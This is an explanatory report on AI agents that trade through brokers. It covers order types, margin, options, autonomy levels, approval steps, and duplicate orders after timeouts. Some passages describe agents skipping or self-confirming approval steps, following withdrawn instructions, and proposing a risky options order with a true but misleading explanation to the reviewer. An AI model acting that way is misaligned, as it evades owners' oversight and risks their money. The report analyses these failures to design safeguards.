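# AI agents that place trades on their own: how they are built, what limits them and how reliable they are

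## Orders, accounts and language-model agents

A trading agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads market data and a user's instructions and chooses trades through software tools. It sends the orders itself, whereas many older systems only recommended trades and left a person to decide whether to act. Most of the direct evidence about trading agents dates from 2026, and much of it comes from companies describing their own products.

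An agent can lose money in several of the same ways as a human investor. Its orders may fill at worse prices than expected, and the broker may sell off the account's holdings if the customer has borrowed too much.

### One purchase, from decision to settlement

Suppose an investor wants to buy 25 shares of XYZ Inc., the invented company in *How Online Stock Trading Works* by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. She enters the order in an app, which sends it to her broker, the firm that holds her account and trades on her behalf. Many investors wrongly assume that the app connects them directly to the market, according to *Executing an Order*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

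The broker first checks the order against its legal obligations and policies, then decides where to trade. It may sell the buyer the shares itself or send the order to an exchange, a public marketplace that quotes the prices buyers and sellers currently want. It may also send the order to an alternative trading system, which is a venue outside the exchanges, or to a wholesale dealer, which often sells from its own stock of shares. Traders call the completed trade a fill. Most small orders fill without trouble, but FINRA notes that an order may fill only in part, or not at all, if the broker cannot find a seller on the order's terms. This risk is higher for large orders and rarely traded stocks.

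The investor then receives a confirmation that she bought 25 shares at $10 each, for a total of $250. A clearing firm compares the two sides' records of the price, the number of shares and the total. Settlement, the transfer of the shares to the buyer and the cash to the seller, follows one business day after the trade. This has been the US standard since May 28, 2024, according to the SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*; before then, settlement took two days. The trade is binding once the order is filled, so if the investor regrets the purchase a minute later, she has to sell the shares at whatever price buyers then offer.

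### Order types and the cost of trading

A traded stock has two prices at any moment. The bid is the highest price a buyer is offering, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. If XYZ has a bid of $9.98 and an ask of $10.00, an investor who buys 25 shares pays $250 and would get back $249.50 if she sold them immediately.

Traders measure such costs in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so 50 cents on $250 is 20 basis points. A person who buys and holds will hardly notice. Software that bought and sold the same $250 worth of stock a hundred times at that spread would lose $50, a fifth of the stake, before any fees.

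A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price. It generally fills at or near the ask for a buyer and the bid for a seller, according to the SEC's *Types of Orders*, but the price is not guaranteed. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a staff bulletin for investors, gives the example of a market order to buy 1,000 shares when the best offer is $3.00. If only 500 shares are available at that price, the other 500 fill at a higher one. If they fill at $3.02, the buyer pays $3.01 on average. Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expected and the price she got, here one cent a share, or about 33 basis points.

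A limit order sets the worst price an investor will accept, but it doesn't guarantee a trade. A limit order to buy at $10 fills only at $10 or less, and if the stock never trades that low, the investor buys nothing.

A stop order becomes a market order when the stock reaches a chosen price, called the stop price. Investors mostly use it to limit a loss. Someone who bought at $10, for example, might place a stop order to sell at $9. The order does not guarantee a sale at that price. If bad news arrives overnight and the stock opens at $8, the stop order becomes a market order at the open and sells near $8. A brief dip can also trigger the sale just before the price recovers. According to SEC staff, some firms use the last completed sale to determine whether the stock has reached the stop price, while others use quoted prices.

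A stop-limit order becomes a limit order when the market reaches the stop price. In the bulletin's example, a sell order with a stop at $3.00 and a limit of $2.50 will never execute below $2.50, so it may not execute at all in a crash. A trailing stop rises with the price, staying a set distance below it, and does not move when the price falls.

Unless the investor specifies otherwise, an order generally expires at the end of the day's regular trading hours. A good-til-canceled order stays open until it fills, somebody cancels it or it reaches the broker's time limit. An agent that loses track of these limits may assume a protective order is still in place when it expired the previous afternoon, or place a second order while the first is still open.

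### Borrowed money and forced sales

Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own money would buy. Stock investors usually get it through a margin account, in which the broker lends part of the purchase price and holds the securities as collateral. They also need a margin account to sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts gives the example of an investor who buys $16,000 of stock with $8,000 of her own money and $8,000 borrowed from her broker. Her equity is the value of the stock minus the loan. The loan stays the same size when the stock falls, so the whole loss comes out of her equity. The bulletin gives the figures for a fall to $12,000, and the other rows below are calculated the same way.

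| Value of the stock | Loan | Her equity | Equity as a share of value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 50% | Starting position |
| $13,333 | $8,000 | $5,333 | 40% | Below this, a broker that requires 40% can sell |
| $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 33% | She is $800 short at that broker, and still safe at one that requires 25% |
| $10,667 | $8,000 | $2,667 | 25% | Below this, she breaches even the lowest requirement FINRA permits |
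| $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | 0% | Her own money is gone |

In the third row, the stock has fallen by a quarter and she has lost half of her own money. With greater leverage, a smaller fall is enough to wipe her out. If she had put up only $1,600 of the same $16,000 position, a 10% fall would have taken all of it.

Federal Reserve rules let an investor borrow up to half the purchase price of eligible stock. She must then keep a minimum share of equity in the account, called the maintenance margin. FINRA requires 25%, and many brokers require 30% to 40%. If her equity falls below the broker's minimum, the broker will usually make a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities. But FINRA's *Margin Disclosure Statement* warns that brokers can sell a customer's holdings without contacting her, and she owes whatever the sale fails to cover. This forced closing of a leveraged position is called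 liquidation. The broker chooses what to sell and can raise its requirement at any time, so liquidation can happen even if neither the owner nor her agent has done anything that day.

FINRA (2026) replaced its day-trading requirements from June 4, 2026, removing the $25,000 minimum for customers it classed as "pattern day traders". Software may open and close many positions in a day, and the change removes one barrier to doing so in a small account. But under the new standards, customers must hold enough equity throughout the day and not only at the close, according to FINRA's *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*. Brokers have until October 20, 2027 to switch over.

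### Options

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) a stock at a fixed price, the strike price, on or before a set date. The buyer pays the seller a premium up front and can lose no more than that. The seller must trade if the buyer uses the right, and some sellers can lose an unlimited amount. One contract usually covers 100 shares, so in the SEC's *An Introduction to Options* a call with a premium of $2.20 per share costs $220. Units are easy to confuse because "one" may mean a share or a contract. Traders often combine two options into a spread, which is unrelated to the bid-ask spread. The Options Industry Council's *Options Glossary* gives the example of buying a call with a strike price of $60 and selling another on the same stock with a strike price of $65. Each contract is a leg of the spread. An investor who ends up with only one leg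 holds a different position from the one she intended, with different risks.

### Algorithmic trading before language models

Computers have carried stock orders since the 1970s and have chosen trades for decades. The FIA, a futures industry trade association, distinguishes algorithmic trading from automated trading in its glossary. In algorithmic trading, software works out the price, timing and quantity of orders, but a person may still place them. In automated trading, the software also places the orders, under the control of a risk manager and of commands in the code. Banks and hedge funds already send orders all day without a person's approval.

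A traditional trading program follows fixed rules. It might buy 25 shares when a stock's average price over the past 20 days rises above its average over the past 50, and sell them when it drops back below. Given the same prices and the same account, it produces the same order every time. Developers can backtest it by running it on years of past prices, and can test it on cases such as a missing price or an empty account. When a test fails, they can reproduce the failure exactly, find the faulty line of code and fix it. Many firms later added machine-learning models that predict prices or returns. These models are harder to inspect, but once their parameters are frozen, they normally give the same prediction for the same data.

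Rule-based trading is not necessarily safe. A program with a mistaken rule repeats the mistake at full speed, and it has no response to an event its developers did not account for. But people can establish in advance how the program will behave, at least in the cases they think to test.

### What a language model adds

Users instruct a language-model agent in ordinary sentences. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, gives the example of telling an agent to buy $100 of a certain stock every time the price falls by 2% or more in a day. This is nearly a fixed rule, but a programmer would still have to decide whether the day starts at the previous close or covers the past 24 hours, and whether a second drop in one afternoon calls for a second purchase. Anyone could then check those decisions in the code. An agent that receives only the sentence makes the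 decisions itself, and may make them differently from one day to the next. Another example asks for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, built from news and industry reports. No short list of fixed rules would capture that request, and the ability to handle such requests is much of the reason for using a language model.

A language model produces only text, so developers give it a list of tools it can use to act, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured piece of text known as a tool call. A call to an order-placing tool, for example, might give a stock symbol and request an order to buy 25 shares with a limit price of $10. Ordinary software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model may then call another tool or stop. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues,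 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides this loop into market perception, memory, reasoning and execution.

A deployed model does not ordinarily learn from its own trades. It relies on the surrounding software to supply a record of earlier activity, in the form of recent messages, notes retrieved from a searchable store, or records from a database. If the software leaves out an open order, the model cannot take that order into account unless it calls a tool to look it up.

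A language-model agent may also make different trades when given the same text twice. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or fragments of words, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Once two runs differ by a single word, each continues from different text and may arrive at a different trade. Developers can reduce this variation by having the software always take the most likely word, but a hosted model's output may still differ between runs because tiny rounding differences can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

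A fixed-rule program that handles a case correctly once will do so every time, but an agent may answer the same case differently, so it needs repeated tests. An agent that breaks a given instruction in 1% of its decisions, each independent of the last, would probably pass a test of 20 decisions. Over 200 decisions, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

### The Model Context Protocol

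Models usually connect to brokers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood describes as an open standard that lets AI agents connect to outside apps and services. The broker runs an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools over the internet. The user adds the server's address to an AI application and logs in to the brokerage account. The application then passes the tool descriptions to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results to the model. Because Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and other applications all support MCP, the same Robinhood address works in each of them, and developers don't have to write separate connecting code. Robinhood (2026) announced its connection on May 27, and Finance Magnates' *Japan’s Robinhood Joins the MCP Craze* describes other brokers following, with some giving agents more autonomy than others.

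MCP standardises the connection but does not limit what an agent may buy through it. Those limits have to come from the broker's tools, the checks behind them and the settings in the user's application. An agent connected to a tool that places orders has order authority, the technical power to send orders that the broker or exchange will carry out. This report examines what designers must change in a system when a language model has that power, which controls limit the damage it can do and how well those controls work in current products. It also examines how reliable agents have been, using evidence from live accounts, simulations and surveys of their safeguards.

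## The difference between giving a signal and sending an order

A signal system recommends a trade but, unlike a trading agent, cannot send the order. Both may use the same model and prices and produce the same recommendation, so the distinction depends on whether the system can send orders, regardless of how capable the model seems.

Whether ChatGPT can place trades depends on the tools it is given. In May 2026 its finance feature could read and analyse a user's financial data but could not trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. When a customer connects ChatGPT to Robinhood through MCP, it gains tools for placing orders and becomes a trading agent.

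An agent's authority to place orders can also differ between accounts. An agent connected to Robinhood can read all of a customer's accounts there but can trade only in the one she opened for it. If it finds that her main account holds too much of one stock, it can recommend a sale, but she has to place the order.

The definition depends on whether the system is technically able to send orders, not on how carefully anyone uses its signals. An investor who copies every recommendation without reviewing it is still using a signal system, although she adds no more protection than a program that forwards the orders.

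### The work a person does before placing an order

Suppose a signal system sends an investor the message "Buy XYZ at $10". She can ask whether the idea makes sense, and might notice that the news behind it is about another company with a similar name. The message gives no quantity, so she decides how much to buy, and only she knows that she needs most of her cash for next week's rent. When she opens her broker's app, she sees XYZ at $11.50 and realises the signal used an old price. She may remember that she already bought 25 shares that morning. If she does nothing, or misses the message because she is in a meeting, no trade takes place.

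When software sends the order, its developers need a substitute for each of these tasks. Sizing is fairly easy to automate, because code can calculate a quantity from the account balance and reject anything above a fixed amount. Code can also discard any price more than a few seconds old, and check open orders and recent fills to avoid buying twice. Judging the idea is much harder to automate, because fixed rules cannot interpret news, and a second model that reads the same misleading article may make the same mistake.

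If the customer is away, a signal system's signal leads to no trade, but an agent keeps trading unless its developers have set explicit rules for when it should not, such as when data is missing or a check fails.

An investor who lets an agent send orders without her approval also loses the broker's order screen. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested its in-app agent in July 2026, an employee who let the agent trade without approval accepted that she might not see the quotes, market data and disclosures that normally appear when a person places a trade. She was responsible for looking them up elsewhere. The public terms may differ, but an owner who isn't looking at the app when her agent trades won't see the order screen either.

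### Five levels of autonomy

Many products fall somewhere between advice and unsupervised trading. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) surveyed language-model agents that trade options and sorted them into five levels, A0 to A4, by what has to happen before an order goes out. The table shows how many of the 26 systems they scored are at each level.

| Level | Approval needed before an order goes out | Systems | Example |
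|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only (A0) | The system cannot place orders | 4 | news-agent, which emails a morning briefing to an options trader |
| Model may only veto (A1) | Fixed code selects the trade, and the model can decline it | 2 | alpaca-options-agent, an entry in a programming contest |
| Person approves every order (A2) | The customer must approve, whatever the settings | 3 | Interactive Brokers |
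| Approval that can be bypassed (A3) | The customer approves, unless the agent clears the step itself or a setting removes it | 7 | tastytrade |
| No approval (A4) | None | 10 | Public |

At the veto level, the model reviews trades that code has already screened, which reverses the usual order. In alpaca-options-agent, ordinary code tests each candidate trade and rejects any that fails. The model sees only the trades that pass and can reject them, but it cannot restore a rejected trade or propose a new one. If someone manipulates the model, the worst it can do is reject a good trade or let through one that the code had already accepted. Theta Desk, the other system at this level, runs ten checks in code before it consults the model. Both use paper trading, which simulates trades at live prices with no real money. Neither is a trading agent in the full sense, because the model does not choose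 the trades.

Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, counting simulated ones. Ten of these have no approval step and seven have one that can be bypassed, so 17 can place orders without a person's approval. Only three require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration: the AI connections offered by the brokers Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, and a trading terminal that one developer built for the crypto options exchange Deribit.

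An agent with an approval step may still be able to place orders that no person has approved. An unofficial connector for Charles Schwab accounts, schwab-mcp, asks its owner to approve each order through Discord, but a documented start-up option called "jesus-take-the-wheel" turns the request off. Another project, trading_skills, runs each order as a rehearsal by default, but the model can make the order real by changing one field in its tool call. Agentic-Trader approves any proposal that passes its coded checks and informs the owner on Slack afterwards. In tasty-agent, the only confirmation rule is a sentence in the model's instructions, and the order tool sends an order on a single call, so Wang and Saxena scored it as having no approval.

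### How much weight the counts can bear

The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and found 765 projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468. They read each of these and identified 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or can block an options decision, or which give a model the tools to do so. The field is very new. Developers created 198 of the 215 projects in 2026, 129 of them in the two weeks around a single contest.

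Scoring all 215 in depth was impractical, so the researchers chose 26. These were all eight broker interfaces they found, both academic systems, the seven open-source projects that at least 20 GitHub users had bookmarked, and nine less popular projects chosen for their unusual designs. Those nine make the sample more varied, but they also mean that 17 out of 22 is not an estimate for options agents in general. Without them, 15 systems can place orders and 13 of those can do so with no mandatory human step, so the hand-picked projects do not explain the high proportion.

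Wang and Saxena worked from papers, code, help pages and product pages, and did not run the agents. They scored each system on the most permissive configuration its documents allow. The 17 bypassable systems are therefore those an owner can run without approving orders, even if some owners leave every approval setting on. The survey does not report how many owners run them without approving orders.

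One person scored the first group of systems, and a language model helped score the 13 added later. No second person scored the systems independently. This matters less for autonomy than for some of the other safeguards, because the code usually shows whether an order tool has a confirmation step. But Interactive Brokers and TradeStation do not publish the code for their connections, so their scores depend on the companies' claims. The survey also excludes trading firms' private systems and agents that trade only stocks.

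### Where current products fall

The survey cites an industry test of 14 brokers, half of which had their own MCP servers for agents by September 2026. The next table shows where the survey places eight broker interfaces. The survey did not score Robinhood's in-app agents, so their row is based on applying the same rule to the company's description of them.

| Product | Step between the model's decision and the order | Level |
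|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | The model drafts an order, and the customer reviews and submits it | Person approves every order |
| TradeStation | The customer approves each trade | Person approves every order |
| Robinhood, outside agents | A preview, which the agent or the customer can skip | Approval that can be bypassed |
| Robinhood, in-app agents | The customer approves each trade, unless she turns the setting off | Approval that can be bypassed |
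| tastytrade | The agent requests a trial run and then confirms the order itself | Approval that can be bypassed |
| Alpaca, OKX, Public and Webull | None: one tool call sends the order | No approval |

These levels describe the broker's side of the connection. Some AI applications ask the user before they run any tool, which would add an approval step even at Public or Webull. But the customer chooses the application and its settings, so the broker cannot rely on that step being there.

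Robinhood's approach changed during 2026. On May 27, Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents in a trial version limited to stocks, and promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". According to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026), customers could preview trades if they wanted to. The credit card Robinhood launched the same day gave customers firmer control, because they could choose to approve every purchase.

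In this first version, approval of a trade depended largely on what the customer had told the agent. Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* says that an agent asked to act without approval could trade without confirmation. The page lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool that places it. A cautious agent would simulate the order, show the customer the result and wait for approval, but an agent could also place the order without simulating it first.

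On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers create inside its app by choosing a model and funding a dedicated account. Approval of each trade is now an account setting that customers see during setup and can change at any time. It is on by default. The headline of Roberts's (2026) Fortune article, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, was slightly premature, since Robinhood described the agents as "coming soon" to eligible US customers. In October, Robinhood's product page for the agents, *Put institutional power to work*, still described approvals as on by default. Outside agents could continue to connect through MCP.

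Although both versions have the same level on the scale, the new default matters because a customer who never opens the settings now gets a system that asks before every trade. In May, whether it asked depended on her wording and the agent's behaviour. The published figures don't show how many customers keep the setting on. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 customers with agentic accounts in September, and Finder, a comparison site, later put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion in trades. Neither source separates approved trades from unapproved ones.

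The crypto exchange Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). AI assistants can trade there within limits the user sets. Spending limits can apply whether or not the user approves each order, so this description fits several levels of the scale. The German broker Scalable Capital later opened its platform to AI assistants for portfolio analysis and "trade initiation". That term also fits several levels, since it could mean sending an order or preparing one for the customer to confirm. tastytrade announced its own server in August 2026.

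### Whether approval makes an agent safe

A customer who approves every order saves herself the typing that a signal system requires, but she has the same protection only if the order screen shows her what matters, she has time to judge it, and she sometimes refuses.

For an ordinary stock order, the approval screen shows nearly all the details, including the company, the quantity, the price and whether the order is to buy or sell. A reviewer has a good chance of noticing an order for the wrong company, or for 2,500 shares when she expected 25. Approval is also a strong defence against an agent stuck in a loop, because each repeated order needs separate approval, even if the agent tries to place the same one 500 times.

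Options are harder to review. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that plans to sell a put with a strike price of $100 and buy another with a strike price of $95, collecting a net $1 per share. If the stock collapses, the customer has to buy it at $100 but can sell it at $95, so the most she can lose is $5 per share less the $1 she collected, or $400 on a contract for 100 shares.

If the agent leaves out the second put and the stock falls to $80, the customer loses $1,900 instead of $400. If the stock falls to zero, she loses $9,900, about 25 times the original maximum. These figures use the same $1 premium as before. In practice she would collect somewhat more because she no longer pays for the second put, which makes the more dangerous order look more attractive. The order still reflects the same view, that the stock will not fall much, and the reviewer sees a routine request to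 sell one put and collect a premium.

The agent's explanation can mislead a reviewer without containing anything false. The agent might point out that the protective put usually expires worthless, which is true in most periods. A reviewer who checked this might approve the order because the claim is correct. She also doesn't see any misleading text that led the agent to propose the order. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both require approval of every order, but an agent connected to either can still propose trades with unlimited potential losses if the customer's account permits them.

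Some of the numbers behind an options order are almost impossible to check by eye. One is implied volatility, the size of the price movements that an option's price reflects. An option costs more when traders expect larger movements. In another of the survey's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call just before a scheduled event, at an implied volatility of 80%. After the event, implied volatility drops to 25%, and the call loses money unless the stock has risen by more than 8.7%. A reviewer who correctly expected the stock to rise 5% would have approved a losing trade, and she would not have seen the problem on a price chart.

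The time available for review can be short. The Deribit terminal waits up to 30 seconds for its owner to respond. In Robinhood's employee test, automated tasks could run as often as once a minute and place one or more trades each time. The company also plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent follow a standing instruction around the clock. Orders that need the customer's approval while she sleeps would have to wait until morning, when prices may have moved. To get the overnight trading that Loops offers, she would have to turn approval off.

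A reviewer protects against harmful orders only by refusing them. Suppose an agent proposes N orders, a share f of them are harmful, and the reviewer refuses a share r of the harmful ones. Then N × f × (1 − r) harmful orders go through. If 1% of 1,000 orders are harmful, a reviewer who catches half of them lets five through, while one who approves everything lets through all ten and adds only delay. The protection therefore depends on r, which may be low if a reviewer who has just approved 99 sensible orders doesn't read the hundredth closely. A survey of documents cannot measure r, but brokers could estimate it from their own logs by counting how often customers refuse orders and examining what happened to the orders those customers approved.

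### Confirmation outside the agent's control

tastytrade's interface has a confirmation step that needs no reviewer. The agent first submits an order as a trial run. The server returns a token, a short code that the agent must send back with the real order within 60 seconds. This prevents an agent from testing one order and then sending another. But the agent that requests the token also redeems it, so an agent that has settled on a harmful order can complete both steps without the customer's knowledge. Trade It, a service that connects agents to several brokers, has a similar weakness: it separates drafting a trade from executing it but lets the agent decide when to execute.

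Wang and Saxena propose sending the confirmation through a channel that the agent cannot operate. The broker might send it to the customer's phone, while the agent has access only to the trading tools. The approval would be tied to a digest of the order, a code calculated from its contents that changes if any detail changes, so the agent could not get approval for one order and submit another. The broker would also calculate and display the largest possible loss. In the example of the two puts, the customer would see a possible loss of $9,900 instead of the $400 she expected, so she could question the order even if she did not understand options.

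This design meets much of the objection about what a reviewer can see, but it does little about time or attention. Asking for approval only where a mistake would be costly could reduce the burden. The News International describes systems that require approval before an agent sells long-term holdings, and The Decoder reported that FINRA has advised brokers to work out where human oversight is needed. A system with selective approval would not reach the survey's level for approval of every order, but it might protect a customer better than one that asks about every $20 purchase until she stops reading the requests.

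Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent. Their examples show what the order systems permit, but nobody yet knows how often agents propose such orders or how often customers approve them. They conclude that requiring approval limits how often an agent acts but not how much a single order can lose. A customer who approves one order a month can still approve the one without the protective put, and it will go through unless the broker has a separate loss limit that rejects it.

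## The path from an instruction to a settled trade

An investor's instruction passes through several pieces of software, such as a broker's loss limit, before it becomes a settled trade. The investor's mandate is what she has told the agent to do and not to do, in text and in settings. The operating layer is everything between the mandate and the settled trade except the model itself.

The table divides the path into eight steps. A signal system also has to gather information, call a model and keep some record of its recommendations, but a person carries out the other steps.

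| Step | What can fail | What a signal system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mandate and the account | The software loads an old instruction or misses an open order | The instruction and market data, but not necessarily the account |
| Assemble the prompt | The prompt omits a rule or contains an old price | The same step |
| Call the model | The model picks a bad trade or doesn't reply | The same step, though a person may catch a bad choice |
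| Parse the reply into an order | The software takes "25" to mean dollars when the model meant shares | Nothing, because a person reads the message |
| Validate the order | A limit is missing, or the check uses an old balance | Nothing, because she decides whether and how much to buy |
| Send the order | The broker's reply never arrives | Nothing |
| Reconcile with the broker's record | The agent trades on the basis of holdings the account doesn't have | Nothing |
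| Log what happened | Nobody can work out why the agent traded | A record of its signals |

### The DX Terminal Pro experiment

DX Research Group, which builds trading agents, ran one such system, DX Terminal Pro, with real money from February 26 to March 18, 2026 (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, 2026). Each of the 3,505 users funded an account, called a vault, with ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. An agent in each vault traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them, on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a program on a blockchain. Users could change their instructions, pause their agents and withdraw uninvested ETH, but they could not choose individual trades.

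Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the software called it about every five minutes for each vault. Over 21 days, the software made 7.5 million calls, which led to roughly 300,000 blockchain actions, or one for every 25 calls. Each swap of one token for another cost 2.3% in fees, more than ten times the cost of buying and immediately reselling the XYZ shares in the earlier example.

Barton and colleagues conclude that the system's reliability came from the operating layer and not from the model alone. Their best evidence comes from tests before launch that changed the prompt but kept the same model. The live run used one model and one prompt template throughout, so it cannot show how much a better model would have helped.

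### From the mandate to a typed order

Before each call, the software read the user's current settings and strategy from the blockchain, which permanently recorded every change, so the system had a single authoritative version of the user's instructions. Without one, an agent may follow instructions its owner has withdrawn. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report that an agent in the group's next system held 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its owner had deleted, and still cited the text three weeks later. They list this as one way an agent's memory can contaminate its decisions.

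The personal trading agent in *AllPath* (2026) keeps each strategy in a file, saves a new version at every change and shows the same text to the owner and the model. For each trading rule, the file also states whether the system notifies the owner, queues an order for approval or trades within fixed caps when the rule applies.

DX Terminal Pro's software then filled in a template to produce the prompt, which contained operating rules, prices and trading volumes, the user's strategies and settings, the vault's holdings, its trading limits, the agent's recent decisions and the time. The prompt also ranked the instructions, so that a strategy the user had marked as high priority came before her general settings. The developers revised the template 24 times before launch because small changes in wording or order altered what the agents did.

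The model had to reply with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe. An observe call recorded a decision not to trade, so the software could tell an agent that had chosen to wait from one that had failed to answer.

Parsing turns the reply into a typed order, in which each field accepts only one kind of value. The symbol must be on a list, for example, and the quantity must be a number. Separate fields for shares and dollars make it clear which one "25" refers to. But parsing checks only the form of an order. An order for 2,500 shares is as well formed as one for 25, so the software still has to check it against the mandate and the account.

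### Settings the model reads and limits it cannot exceed

DX Terminal Pro gave users five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. The software turned these settings into guidance in the prompt. Users could also set two limits that code outside the model enforced: a maximum trade size, between 5% and 100% of the available ETH, and a maximum slippage, between 0.10% and 50%.

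Suppose a user sets the trade-size slider low, expecting trades of about 5% of her ETH, and sets the maximum at 20%. If the model submits an order to spend 60%, the code rejects it, but an order for 15% goes through, even though it is three times what she expected. Only the maximum, not the slider, limits how much one trade can put at risk.

The prompt also included the maximum so that the model could avoid proposing orders the code would reject, but the code enforced the limit whether or not the model complied. A high-priority strategy could override the sliders but not the maximum trade size, the slippage limit or the list of permitted tokens.

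*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes an open framework for building trading agents that likewise lets the model only propose orders. A separate program checks each proposal against permissions the user has granted for that brokerage account. These permissions cover the instruments, order size, total exposure, leverage and daily activity, and they expire. A strategy that did well in a backtest gets no additional permission to trade. The framework passed all 200 of its tests of trading authority, but these ran offline with a simulated broker. They show that the code blocks the cases its developers thought of, but they don't measure how it performs during a real outage.

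DX Terminal Pro also limited what the agent's software could do with the vault. Its operator role could swap tokens, but it could not withdraw funds, change the user's settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call arbitrary programs on the blockchain. This is least privilege, the practice of giving software only the permissions its task requires. Someone who took complete control of the model still could not have used this role to send a user's ETH to their own account.

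The agents could still have lost the user's money by trading. At 2.3% per swap, moving a whole vault in and out of one token ten times would cost about 37% of its value in fees (1 − 0.977²⁰), even if the price never changed. At one decision every five minutes, this would take less than two hours. The prompt told agents to wait about 40 minutes before buying back a token they had just sold, but a model may not follow its prompt. Least privilege prevents theft by withdrawal, but the system needs separate limits on trading losses.

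### What the 99.9% settlement rate leaves out

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled. A transaction counted as valid only if the software could parse the model's reply, the order passed the checks and the software sent it, so the figure excludes malformed replies and rejected orders. On a blockchain, a swap settles when the network records it, without the one-day wait for US stocks.

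The settlement rate measures how often orders that passed the checks went on to settle. It does not measure how often the model proposed an acceptable order, or whether a settled trade was what the user had asked for. If a model proposes 1,000 trades and the checks reject 100, a tenth of the proposals were unusable. But if 899 of the remaining 900 settle, the settlement rate is still 99.9%. These numbers are invented, because the paper doesn't report how many proposals the checks rejected. Many rejections would not necessarily be a bad sign, since the checks are there to reject bad orders.

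The same paper gives a second figure of 99.9%, from an internal test of how often a model built a correct swap on Ethereum. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time in March 2026. Adding the group's checks and other parts of its operating layer raised the rate to 99.9%. This is more direct evidence for the layer's value because the test compares the same model with and without it. But the paper does not give the number of attempts, and nobody outside the group has repeated the test.

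### How 24 shares become 48

Suppose an investor tells her agent to buy 24 shares of XYZ. The agent sends the order and the broker fills it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The software reports a timeout, which the agent treats as a failed order. It sends the order again, and the account now holds 48 shares. A limit of 25 shares per order would not have prevented this, because each order was for only 24.

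When an order times out, the agent cannot tell whether the order or the broker's reply was lost. *Vibe-Trading* classes such an order as unresolved rather than failed, and requires the software to check the broker's records before it sends anything again.

A unique order identifier makes that check reliable. Before contacting the broker, the software creates an identifier, such as order-7301, saves it and includes it in the order. If no reply arrives, it checks the status of order-7301 with the broker. If the broker has filled the order, the software records the 24 shares and stops. If the broker has no record of it, the software can send the order again under the same identifier. A broker that accepts each identifier only once will then fill just one of the two, even if the original arrives late. The software saves the identifier first because a program that crashed after sending the order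 but before saving the identifier would restart with no record of the first attempt and create a new one. Wu and colleagues do this in their connection to the broker Alpaca.

Without such an identifier, an agent can check the broker's records before resending an order, but this often fails when the first order is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated tasks in which nine models charged customers, sent emails and used other services. None involved trading, but the problem is the same. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because the check found nothing, and both requests then took effect.

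Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the longest possible delay is known. For the first hour, an order that has vanished and one that will arrive an hour late give the agent the same evidence, a timeout and no order in the broker's records. An agent that reliably completes the purchase within five minutes when the first order has vanished must therefore also send a second order when the first is only late, so it ends up with 48 shares.

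Waiting helps if delays are short and predictable. When Li varied the delays between 40 seconds and two hours, models following a rule to wait an hour before checking completed only 84% of tasks exactly once. The average task took 50 simulated minutes, and a stock's price could have moved a long way by then. Letting the models attach an identifier to every action, with no other change, cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

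In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent its first attempt without an identifier or changed the identifier when it tried again. Agents retried a delayed request under its original identifier 432 times without producing a duplicate. Of the 56 cases in which the first attempt had no identifier, 68% ended in a duplicate, as did both cases in which the model made up a new identifier for the second attempt. It is therefore safer for ordinary code to assign the identifier and keep it fixed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating it from the agent, the action, its contents and the time period. In trading, however, two deliberate purchases of 24 shares in the same period would share an identifier, so the broker could drop one. A retry just after the period ended would get a new identifier, so the order could fill twice.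 Creating one identifier per decision and saving it avoids both problems.

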